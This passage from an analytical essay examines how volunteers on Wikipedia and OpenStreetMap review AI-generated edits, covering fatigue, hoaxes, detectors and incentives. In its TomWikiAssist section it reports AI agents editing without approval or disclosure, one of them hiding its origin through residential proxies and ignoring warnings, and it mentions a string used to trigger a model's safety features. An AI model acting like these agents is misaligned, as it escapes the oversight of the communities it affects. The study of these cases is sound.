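A project with a load slightly above 1 would behave like this, falling behind in ordinary months and catching up during drives. Drives work because N and h can rise for a month. They help much less with a permanent increase in E, because nobody can sustain 80 reviews a day.

Articles were still waiting for review in 2026. A bot sorts them by subject, and on 25 March its science and technology list, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026), contained 603, including one from September 2025 about a former Australian fertiliser company. A month later the linguistics list, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026), contained only 62, including one from July 2025 about the Munda languages. Articles like these may wait longest because few reviewers feel able to judge them. Adding reviewers wouldn't help much with the Munda article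 unless some of them knew linguistics.

There is also evidence that volunteers can cope. Wikipedia puts the number of new English articles at around 200,000 a year recently, compared with more than 580,000 in 2006, though reviewers then rarely had to wonder whether a well-written article with real sources was false. One editor interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that most poorly written AI text had already been removed, usually quickly. This fits the evidence that obvious vandalism is also removed quickly.

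The strain was clearer in disputes about editors' conduct. The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2025) noted a large increase in arguments over AI between August and October 2025. A significant proportion of conduct cases at the administrators' incidents board involved misuse of a language model, or an accusation of it. Before the March 2026 rule, these cases had become a main complaint of editors who felt overwhelmed. Each case can take many people's time, and there are fewer administrators than patrollers. The month after the rule, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reported a new drop in the number of active administrators.

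### Tired reviewers and rare mistakes

People who check hundreds of similar items get worse at it, even when they have enough time. The load formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every check as equally good.

Part of the reason is that bad items are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues ran laboratory searches modelled on airport baggage screening and found that people missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. After a long run of harmless pictures, they gave up searching too soon. Vandalism on OpenStreetMap is rarer still, at roughly 0.2% of changesets by Mapbox's estimate.

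Software that puts risky edits first gives patrollers fewer edits to read and makes bad edits more common among them, which keeps patrollers alert. More accurate AI agents would make bad edits rarer and patrollers less alert. If an agent's error rate fell from one edit in ten to one in 500, patrollers would probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

A more recent experiment comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command.

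Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace the requests, so the result suited it. The testers also had no reason to protect the practice project they were working on, and the requests interrupted another task. Patrollers have chosen to review and usually care about the result, so they should do better than 13.6%. The fall during a session is more worrying, because a patroller may easily check 50 edits in an evening.

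Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. Plans may need more changes than commands do, but people may pay more attention to one large decision than to 50 small ones. The second explanation would favour asking volunteers to approve an agent's whole task, as Wikipedia's bot process does, and then to check a sample of its edits.

Because of fatigue, a project can clear its backlog and still let more bad edits through. Suppose volunteers have time to read half the edits and catch 80% of the bad ones they read, so they catch 40% of all bad edits. If they then spend half as long on each edit, they can read them all but catch only 30% of the bad ones, so the share that gets through rises from 60% to 70%.

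### The New York label

In 2018 a human reviewer let through vandalism that volunteers and software had already caught. On 10 August someone renamed New York City and several of its landmarks on OpenStreetMap with antisemitic and neo-Nazi phrases. Mappers quickly reverted the edits and blocked the account, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), but by then the edits had entered the review system of Mapbox, which supplied maps to Snapchat, Foursquare and New York's bike-hire scheme.

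Mapbox's software flagged the new city name on 16 August, and a reviewer approved it by mistake. On 30 August the name appeared on customers' maps for four hours. Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer complained.

Writing for Mapbox in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Gundersen said the company reviewed about 70,000 map changes on an average day and blocked around 50 cases of vandalism from OpenStreetMap, or one for every 1,400 changes. He said at least one person approved each review. Mapbox's *Response to Hate Speech Attack* says that software flagged more than 70,000 changes a day for people to check.

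At ten seconds each, 70,000 checks would keep 24 people busy for a full working day. Each person would see about 2,900 changes, only two of them vandalism. Mapbox didn't say that its reviewer was tired or rushed, but this kind of work makes people prone to miss things. The software's warning was also vague. It marked the change as significant because New York is a major place, but it didn't treat the word "Jew" as an extra risk because many legitimate names contain it.

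Gundersen blamed a system in which one person's mistake could let a bad edit through, and promised a second review. If two reviewers each miss one bad edit in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. A second review also doubles m, so a volunteer project would have time for it only on edits that would do unusual harm, such as a change to the name of a large city. Mapbox might have avoided this mistake with less work by comparing the label with the live map before publishing it, because OpenStreetMap's volunteers had restored the right name almost three weeks earlier.

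### Rules that make each check cheaper

English Wikipedia has tried to reduce m by letting volunteers remove some AI text without examining every claim. The first such rule, adopted in August 2025, allows some AI-generated articles to be deleted without the usual seven-day discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that rapid generation is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

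Under the new rule, an administrator can delete an AI-generated article without discussion if there is evidence that nobody reviewed it. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes two kinds of evidence: phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about", and plainly false citations, such as one to a book that doesn't exist.

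An administrator can confirm either in a minute or two, with little risk of deleting good work. But the rule catches only careless people. Of the 178 articles Wiki Education reviewed, about 12 (7%) had fake sources, while around 120 or more cited real sources that did not support the text. Speedy deletion would have left most of those 120 for volunteers to check claim by claim.

The second rule, Wikipedia's 2026 guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, goes much further by letting volunteers judge an editor's history instead of each edit. It applies if administrators have blocked the editor for using AI and the editor has had time to appeal (usually about a week), if the editor has become inactive, or if the editor admits using AI and agrees to the clean-up. Otherwise, volunteers must first reach agreement on a noticeboard.

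Volunteers may then revert the editor's contributions without reading them if their timing and pattern match edits that were very likely AI-generated. If the editor was the only significant author of an article, volunteers can propose deleting it. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case and deletes the article if nobody has objected. Anyone may restore the text, but only after reviewing all of it and its sources.

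Suppose an editor has added AI text to 200 articles. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours. Volunteers might instead spend five hours establishing the pattern and another hour reverting everything. If 60 of the 200 contributions were sound, the encyclopedia would lose those too. Finding and restoring them would require much of the checking that reverting everything was meant to avoid, so in most cases probably nobody would do it.

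Facebook had a similar reason to group edits when it reviewed changes to OpenStreetMap for its own maps. Facebook's *MaRS* reports that OpenStreetMap receives up to 5 million changes a day, and describes a tool that groups them into "logical changesets" and software that reviews them automatically. A reviewer can still keep the good changes in a group, whereas presumptive removal discards the whole group.

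### The price in good work

Wiki Education's review allows a rough estimate of how much good work presumptive removal would delete. More than two-thirds of the 178 flagged articles failed verification, so removing them all unread would have lost at most 59 sound articles and saved about half the staff a month of work. That seems a reasonable trade for a volunteer project. It would be a bad one if 95% of AI contributions were sound, because the rule would remove 19 good edits for every bad one. The case for presumptive removal depends on the error rate, which newer models may lower, so editors should measure it again from time to time.

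Volunteer review may also harm editors who did nothing wrong. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article. They complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, without success. This is one side of a single dispute and can't show how common such mistakes are.

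*LLMs in Wikipedia* suggests that newcomers face more suspicion. Other editors tended to accept AI-assisted work from experienced editors but to call out and reject it from new ones. The difference was partly deserved, because experienced editors were better at making the text meet Wikipedia's standards. But one interviewee had seen people severely criticise a good article simply because AI had helped to write it. As with automatic reverts, losing newcomers now would lower N in later years.

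### What would settle the question

To estimate how often presumptive removal is wrong, experienced editors could check 200 randomly chosen removed contributions against their sources, without knowing why they were removed. Counting restored edits would not show this, because most people will never notice what was removed. If 10% of the sample were sound, the true figure would probably lie between about 6% and 14%. The same editors could check 200 articles that patrollers had approved to see how much bad text gets through.

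To calculate the review workload, a project would need monthly counts of incoming edits, completed checks and active reviewers, and a small study of how long checks take. It could measure fatigue by adding known bad edits to the review queue, on copies that never go live, and comparing how often patrollers catch the first and the fiftieth. Patrollers would have to agree to this in advance, or they might reasonably feel tricked.

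Korean Wikipedia could provide an answer sooner. Song and colleagues' data ends on the day the daily limit began, so it can't show whether the limit worked. But WikiVault labels its edits and volunteers keep a list of translations awaiting review, so anyone could compare how many new articles have been added since February with how many have been checked. If the list is still growing, the limit is too high for the reviewers the project has.

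## Can reviewers recognise a harmful AI edit?

Keeping up with the queue of edits only helps if reviewers notice the bad ones. Patrolling developed to catch obvious damage, such as obscenities, blanked pages or a river dragged across a town. A patroller can spot these in seconds without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose an AI agent adds a sentence to Wikipedia's article on the town of Tarnley, saying that its mill closed in 1934 and citing page 212 of a real county history. The grammar is good, the footnote is correctly formatted, and 1934 is a believable year. But page 212 only describes the mill's machinery, and the mill closed in 1951. A patroller can't see these errors at a glance and may not have the book.

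A patroller might wonder both whether AI wrote a sentence and whether the sentence is true. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A careful editor could have used a chatbot and checked every word, and a local historian could have misremembered a date without using AI. Authorship does matter on English Wikipedia, where editors can now remove AI text without showing that it contains an error, but a wrong date misleads readers whoever wrote it.

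### What hoaxes by people showed

People were getting well-made falsehoods past patrollers long before chatbots. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles on English Wikipedia. A patroller had checked each article when it was new, someone had flagged it as a hoax then or later, and editors had deleted it. The study measured the time between the patroller's check and the flag.

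| Time since the patroller's check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | About 99% |

Patrolling therefore worked well when a hoax was new, but much less well after that. A hoax that had survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. One elaborate article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

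These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has found. Kumar and colleagues ran a classifier over Wikipedia's history and found an article about "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had been on the site for six years and 11 months.

Successful hoaxes tended to look more like proper Wikipedia articles than failed ones. Failed hoaxes averaged 92% plain text, with hardly any links, footnotes or information boxes, compared with 71% for hoaxes that lasted at least a month and attracted readers, and 58% for legitimate articles. Appearance also misled editors into flagging real articles as hoaxes. Those articles averaged 81% plain text, more than the successful hoaxes. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of this research, notes that even trained patrollers approved long hoaxes with plenty of references.

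Formatting was still a useful clue, because a hoaxer had to work to get it right. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) also found, in a smaller set, that hoaxes had more plain text and fewer links to outside websites than other new articles. A chatbot can produce headings, links and footnotes in seconds, so patrollers can learn much less from them now.

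Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people could judge an article by reading it. They chose 64 successful hoaxes and 64 real articles that closely matched them in length, links and formatting. Paid online workers saw one of each side by side and had to pick the hoax without searching the web. The workers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier scored 86% on the same pairs, but only 47% when it could use only the articles' appearance.

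The classifier did well because it could also use the age of the creator's account, the creator's earlier edits, and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before. The workers were ordinary readers. Patrollers who can search the web and check an editor's history should score higher than 66%, by a margin that depends on how often they search.

The extra clues would help little with the Tarnley mill, because Tarnley is a real town, other articles have mentioned it for years, and the new sentence's links all lead to real pages. The study covered only articles about invented subjects, because Wikipedia has no way to mark a single false fact inside a mostly correct article. A well-meaning person with a chatbot is more likely to add a false fact than to invent a town. The classifier's 86% therefore probably doesn't apply to most AI edits, and harmful ones may not be removed as quickly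 as most hoaxes were.

### Real sources that don't support the text

The best evidence on this kind of error comes from Wiki Education's review of the 178 articles that Pangram had flagged. Staff had become suspicious in early 2025 when they noticed bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. The usual problem was the one in the Tarnley example, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Invented sources, which staff had expected to find, were rare.

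Wiki Education says most of the edits it reverted "seemed acceptable with a cursory review". Its experienced staff proposed deleting several articles whose content they considered entirely made up, but other editors removed the proposals. Wiki Education attributed the disagreement to differing opinions about AI.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true. An article might correctly state that a mill closed in 1934 but cite the wrong book. The share of false statements may therefore be lower than the share of unsupported ones. Wikipedia's rules still call for removing unsupported sentences, since readers can't check them.

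Wiki Education also reported no comparable review of the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Students misread sources on their own too, and nobody knows how many of those articles would have failed the same check. That number matters to anyone who wants to use AI authorship to predict whether an article is accurate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new articles, 100 are AI-written and 70 of those fail verification. If 10% of the 900 human-written articles also fail, that adds another 90. Even a perfect AI detector would find only 70 of the 160 failing articles, and 30 of the 100 it flagged would be fine.

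Wiki Education treats a flag from the AI detector Pangram only as a reason to check the sources. It has planned an exercise in which new students try to verify flagged text from an earlier student's work against the cited source. This teaches them to check accuracy, which they will need to do even if detectors stop working.

### How well people spot AI text

Most people can't tell AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments. In six of them, with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written personal profiles 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance and preferred the AI's poems for rhythm and beauty.

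People who use chatbots a lot are much better at recognising AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found five such people who performed very well, while people who rarely or never used language models did badly but were still confident. According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide by the volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup, the frequent users correctly identified 90% of AI text and mistook 3.3% of human text for AI.

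Even that error rate produces many false accusations when AI text is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, reviewers as good as these experts would catch 45 of them. They would also flag about 31 of the 950 human-written articles as AI-written, so roughly four in ten flags would be wrong.

The guide lists signs that a chatbot wrote the text. As of October 2026, the most common include leftover chatbot formatting codes, AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about which sources were available, and vague claims that one thing is connected with another. Chatbots also tend to exaggerate a subject's importance. One of the guide's examples describes the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics".

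The phrase "pivotal moment" is a good reason to suspect a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether 1989 is the right year. The guide warns editors not to treat the signs as the problem itself, because removing them can make AI text harder to detect. An editor who deletes "pivotal moment" without checking the date improves the article's style but removes the best clue that the date needs checking.

### How well detectors do

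Commercial detectors rarely mistake ordinary human-written prose for AI output. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human-written texts in a sample that included Wikipedia pages and news articles, although with so few texts the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran Pangram on student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, and it classified all of them as human. Pangram made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, which contained little continuous prose.

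Partly AI-written text is harder to identify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, so anything they flagged was a false alarm. Both rarely labelled these essays plain "AI", but GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident results also counted. Wikis receive a lot of mixed text, because people often ask a chatbot to reword or extend their own writing.

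Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. Since nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

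*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic test for Wikipedia, is less encouraging. Four freely available detectors were each more than 93% accurate on articles that GPT-4o had written from a bare request for a Wikipedia article. When the model did tasks that editors actually use chatbots for, such as continuing someone's paragraph with the help of retrieved sources, summarising an article, or making a biased sentence neutral, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

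Detectors that the team trained specifically for these tasks did better, reaching about 90% on summaries but only 64% on single English sentences. The test didn't include Pangram or GPTZero, so it doesn't contradict their good results elsewhere. The AI models that wrote the text date from between 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones may not be as easy to catch.

The same study found that GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, wrote more accurate paragraphs when it received relevant source passages along with its instructions. For English introductory paragraphs, the score for agreement with the facts in the human-written originals rose from about 0.05 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The careful use of AI that fools detectors is therefore also likely to produce fewer errors. Detectors are best at catching people who paste in a chatbot's answer to a one-line prompt, so they are more useful for choosing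 which edits to check than for enforcing a ban.

### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, volunteers on English Wikipedia caught an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude writing articles from its own account, TomWikiAssist. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the chief technology officer of a financial technology firm. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that Jacobs thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding them.

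The agent's new articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", the last two about AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that editors accepted some of its changes at first. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that might pass a casual review. New-page patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

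The reviewers seem to have recognised the style rather than found an error. *Being Flagged* (2026), a 7 March post on the agent's blog, says the patroller who left the warning hadn't checked the agent's citations. Another editor had separately pointed out citation errors in the Constitutional AI article. The post says the agent's typical mistakes were wrong years, badly filled-in citation templates and poor judgments about which subjects deserve an article, and that it did not invent sources. This is an AI's description of its own work, and none of the accounts reports an independent check of the articles' claims.

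The agent added a disclosure to its user page only after the warning. An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Chaotic Enby, the administrator who later proposed the rule against AI text, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. When the agent resumed posting on its talk page a few days later, an editor tried the string again, but it didn't work. According to The Wikipedian, an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. The agent complained about the editors' conduct, and an administrator then stopped it from posting on its talk page too.

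Some later reports make the case look bigger or tidier than it was. Gizmodo repeats the agent's claim that it had been editing "for weeks", but The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK date its first edits to the first week of March, less than a week before patrollers flagged it. None of the reports gives the number of edits. TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, described itself as editing "at scale", while The Wikipedian described its pace and volume as similar to a person's. The block came before the broader rule of 20 March, although an existing guideline already barred AI from writing new articles from scratch.

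The agent's blog is weak evidence about anything beyond what the agent posted, and Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. According to the blog, Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and he didn't review the edits before they went live. If this is true, the patrollers were the first people to check them.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on an administrators' noticeboard. It was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles, had disclosed nothing, and was ignoring warnings. It also used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections and make an account's origin hard to trace. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

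Patrollers deserve credit for catching both accounts without any help from the operators, but these two cases don't show how many other agents were editing. Patrollers caught every undisclosed agent on Wikipedia that month if there were only two, but just 1% of them if there were 200. In a discussion quoted by The Wikipedian, one editor thought that any participant could run an agent on the site undetected. Agents that write in an obvious chatbot style are the easiest to catch, so the known agents are probably clumsier than agents in general.

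### Wrong numbers in maps and data

A map edit gives a reviewer even less evidence. Suppose an agent adds a pharmacy in Tarnley and enters its latitude as 51.4823 instead of 51.4832. This puts the pharmacy about 100 metres too far south, perhaps on the next street, and nothing in the number's format reveals the mistake. A detector of AI writing could examine only the changeset comment, and the result would show only who or what wrote that comment.

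Some errors are still easy to spot. If the agent had swapped the two middle digits and entered 51.4382, the pharmacy would be five kilometres away, possibly in a field. Software can catch many such mistakes with simple rules, such as flagging a shop in a lake or a town with a negative population. These rules would miss the 100-metre error. They would also miss a population of 18,642 where the census table has 18,462, a difference of only 1%.

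In the hoax experiment, when the real and fake articles matched in appearance, a classifier that used only appearance did no better than guessing. Patrollers may have the same difficulty with a wrong coordinate, which looks the same as a right one. They would have to rely on the account's history or check the pharmacy's location some other way. Account history works badly for an agent that is usually right, because after it has placed 500 pharmacies correctly, a patroller has good reason to trust the 501st, even if it is in the wrong street.

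Structured data is also faster to check than prose, because a program can compare it with a reference. If the agent on the 600-town census task had mistakenly copied figures from the previous census, each figure might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it in isolation. A program could compare all 600 with the current table in seconds and find nearly every error, whereas people would need weeks to check 600 cited sentences against books.

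Reviewers can check an edit against a reference only if an independent one exists. Census offices publish population tables, but there may be no reliable list of Tarnley's pharmacies and their exact positions. If the agent took a pharmacy's position from a faulty business directory, comparing the map with that directory would make the mistake look correct. Aerial images might show the right building without showing what is inside it. Someone who knows the street or is willing to walk down it would then have to check the edit.

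### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Adding known errors to a copy of the review queue, with volunteers' consent, would measure how many false statements reviewers recognise as well as measuring fatigue. A copy is safer than the live site, where false statements can spread elsewhere before anyone removes them. For example, a hoaxer invented an Aboriginal Australian god called "Jar'Edo Wens", and a non-fiction book later included it as a real one.

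To separate the effect of authorship from that of accuracy, the researchers could take a person's and an AI's wording of each statement and pair each wording with either a source that supports it or one that doesn't. Each reviewer would see only one of the four combinations for each statement. If reviewers rejected the AI's wording equally often whether or not the source supported it, they would be judging the style. They would be checking the facts if they rejected unsupported statements equally often regardless of who wrote them.

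The test should also include several kinds of error, because an overall catch rate could hide large differences between them. Reviewers might catch nearly every obscenity and most invented books but few unsupported citations or swapped digits. If reviewers caught half of 200 planted errors of one kind, the measured catch rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

The main difficulty is keeping the planted errors realistically rare. At one error per 100 edits, planting 200 errors would require 20,000 reviews. At five minutes each, those reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours, or all the time the 100 volunteers in the earlier example could give over 20 days. Planting one error in every ten edits would cut the work to about 170 hours, but reviewers find more errors when errors are common. A project could run the shorter test and treat the result as a best case, especially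 since people who know they are being tested tend to be more careful.

Reviewers could practise on *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 hoax articles and about 30,000 real ones on similar subjects, but its hoaxes are whole articles. A more valuable test would use single false statements copied from real AI edits, such as the unsupported sentences that Wiki Education found.

A project could also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If they caught 25% of the planted errors and found 30 real ones in the same queue, the queue probably contained about 120 real errors, of which they missed about 90. The estimate would be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

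## Why would anyone look and report?

A patroller who could recognise that the closing date given for Tarnley's mill is wrong still has to find the county history and turn to page 212. Nobody pays her to do this, and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

Suppose an AI agent wrongly marks a closed bridge near Tarnley as open. Over the next month, 200 drivers follow the map to the bridge and each lose two minutes turning round. One person could check the closure and correct the map in 20 minutes. The table shows how many minutes a single driver loses in each case.

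| | Somebody else corrects the map | Nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| The driver corrects it | 20 | 20 |
| The driver leaves it | 0 | 2 |

In both columns, the driver loses less time by leaving it. If all 200 drivers reason this way, they lose 400 minutes in total because none of them would spend 20. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to provide it.

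Correcting the bridge doesn't stop the agent, either. Someone has to report the account or write to its operator, which might take another 20 minutes, and the benefit goes to every town the agent would have edited next. *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons*, quotes the social theorist Jon Elster on the same problem in trade unions. Members gain if they all shun workers who refuse to join, but each member would rather leave the shunning to others, because "punishment almost invariably is costly to the punisher". Elster calls this a second-order free-rider problem. Rewarding the people who punish doesn't solve it, because someone then has to provide the reward.

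Some people would still correct the bridge on the map. A haulage firm that sends 15 drivers that way would lose 30 minutes, so it gains by fixing the map even if nobody else helps. Someone who walks past the barrier every day could make the correction in a minute. A mapper who enjoys the work, or wants the respect of other mappers, may not mind spending the 20 minutes.

### How fishers and farmers do it

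Ostrom (1990), a political scientist, studied irrigation systems, fisheries, pastures and forests that their users had managed for generations. In the commons that lasted, users policed each other, although standard theory predicted they wouldn't. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, and people who broke a rule usually faced a small penalty first and a heavier one if they kept breaking it.

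Monitoring often took little extra effort because of how the users had arranged the work. On many irrigation canals, farmers take water in turns. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a little more time, but the next farmer is already there waiting, so neither has to make a special trip to catch the other cheating.

Monitors also benefited from the work. In parts of Spain, the canal guards kept a share of the fines, and farmers could dismiss a guard who neglected the job. Someone who caught a rule-breaker gained status. A monitor who caught nobody still learned that the others were following the rules, and could keep following them too without feeling like a "sucker".

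The small first penalties puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying the police. The economics of crime held that a penalty should outweigh what the offender stood to gain, but these penalties were often far smaller. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), Ostrom explains that the first penalty works mainly by showing the offender and everyone else that someone noticed the offense.

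The same chapter reports two checks on these ideas. A student of Ostrom's reviewed 33 papers that tested all eight principles, and judged 24 moderately or highly supportive and five negative. A separate analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor each other, and that forests were in better condition where they did. This doesn't prove that monitoring improved the forests, since people may be more likely to monitor a forest that is still in good condition.

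### From fish to data

People can use data without leaving less for others, so nobody can overuse the map of Tarnley by looking at it. Ostrom's own example of such a good is a weather forecast. Fish are different, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for every other boat.

This removes the usual reason for breaking the rules of a commons, which is to take more than one's share, but it also weakens the reason to watch. A farmer whose neighbour takes water past their turn loses water that same day. Most Wikipedia readers will never open the article about the mill, and those who do will probably believe the date.

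Patrollers' time does run out. When a volunteer spends an hour checking one operator's agent, they can't spend that hour on anyone else's edits. The OpenStreetMap Foundation makes a similar point when it asks mappers who are unhappy with a Data Working Group ruling to consider, before appealing to the board, whether the issue is important enough for more volunteers to spend time on it. In Ostrom's terms, reviewers' attention is a shared resource that agents' operators are drawing from.

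Open projects follow some of Ostrom's principles closely. Their patrollers are users, and OpenStreetMap's zero-hour block is a first sanction that does little more than inform. The list of blocks is public, so other mappers learn from it too. But lasting commons also have clear boundaries, while open wikis deliberately let in almost anyone. Lasting commons also roughly match what people take out to what they put in. Ostrom warns that when some users get the benefits but contribute little, the others stop following the rules. An operator who adds 600 unchecked articles and leaves volunteers to review them is such a user.

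### Why people patrol anyway

Ballatore calls much anti-vandalism work dull and unrewarding, and says local pride is an important reason mappers do it. A resident of Tarnley who checks the newcomer feed is protecting streets that she knows and probably drew herself. Her local knowledge also makes each check easier. The drawback is that checking is concentrated where the volunteers are. Open maps cover wealthy neighbourhoods and tourist destinations better than other places, and Ballatore expects the same divides to affect policing.

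Members of a clearly defined group were also more likely to help fight vandalism, according to research on Wikipedia that Ballatore cites. Wikipedia's Counter-Vandalism Unit gives its members medals and badges. WikiMapia awards points automatically, and users with enough points get better monitoring tools and more power over other users.

Two sets of experiments tested whether awards make people do more. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) selected 200 editors from the most active 1% on English Wikipedia. None had ever received a barnstar, an award that any editor can post on another's page. The researchers gave barnstars to 100 of these editors at random. Over the next 90 days, the recipients' median productivity was 60% higher than that of the others. Of the 19 editors who stopped editing, only five had received a barnstar.

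The experiment counted all edits to articles without separating out reverts, so the recipients may have patrolled more or simply written more. The effect seems to depend on who gets the award. In a 2014 follow-up with less active editors, Restivo and van de Rijt found that barnstars raised output only among the top 1%. Less active editors who received one were more likely to leave.

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, got a better result with newcomers to German Wikipedia. Each month for 11 months, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers, then randomly chose 150 of the remaining newcomers to receive an award called the "Edelweiss with Star". In the following month, 42% of recipients edited again, compared with 35% of those who received nothing. A smaller difference lasted for a year. One recipient wrote that the award showed that "contributions,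 even if they may be small, are recognized here".

The Edelweiss came from an official scheme with respected editors' names attached, which may be why it kept newcomers editing when barnstars didn't. Recipients also did more of the work behind the scenes. In the first month, 19% of them took part in discussion pages, compared with 13% of the others, and 8% edited the pages where volunteers run Wikipedia, compared with 6%. These are the most relevant results for patrolling, which Gallus didn't measure.

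Awards cost almost nothing, so a wiki could give one for finding an agent's errors. It should not base the award on the number of reverts, which would favour people who revert quickly over people who spend half an hour checking a source. Gallus also notes that awards lose their value if too many people have them.

Companies that use the data have a more ordinary motive, which is to protect their own products. Mapbox paid people to review changes to OpenStreetMap because its customers would see the mistakes, as they did in New York. Like the haulage firm in the bridge problem, such a company checks because it would lose more from a mistake than it spends on checking. But if it blocks a bad edit from its own maps without correcting the shared one, other users gain nothing. It also has little reason to check places where it has few customers.

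### When the editor is an agent

Much of the benefit to a patroller of writing to a newcomer comes later. If 20 minutes of explanation turns a careless mapper into a good one, the project may gain years of work, and the patroller may gain a colleague. The patroller can't expect either from an agent that starts its next run from the same instructions, because it won't retain the explanation.

A report that reaches someone who can change those instructions is worth much more than a talk with one newcomer. Suppose it would prevent 100 bad edits that each take five minutes to find and undo. That would save 500 minutes, so a 20-minute report is worth the project's time if it has more than a 4% chance of reaching such a person. But the patroller spends the 20 minutes without seeing the time saved, and often gets no reply. The operator may be anonymous, the developer may have no public address for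 such reports, and a company that fixes the problem may never tell the person who reported it.

A developer could run an inexpensive test of how much it matters that reports go unanswered. It could answer a random half of reports with an automatic receipt and the other half with a message from a named employee explaining what had changed. If more of the second group sent another report within 90 days, the personal replies would be worth paying for. Gallus's results suggest they might be, since award recipients often mentioned that somebody had noticed their work.

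Small first sanctions also lose much of their force. They work on farmers because a farmer has one name and keeps meeting the same neighbours. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have tried most of the mild remedies on people who sent them AI-written reports of security flaws. According to LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, added a form that required people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, presumably on people who had a reputation to lose.

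Some volunteers also feel that they are doing unpaid testing for a company. This complaint motivated much of the support for English Wikipedia's rule against AI text, and the essay that describes a social contract between editors makes it more politely. Stenberg reports a similar problem with proposed changes to curl's code in the 24 October 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, *Daniel's week*. He describes contributors who paste in long AI explanations, and suspects that some of them don't understand what their agent has produced. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposals open at once, whether or not they use AI. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells people who report flaws that "it is your responsibility to invest a few extra minutes" in making the message digestible.

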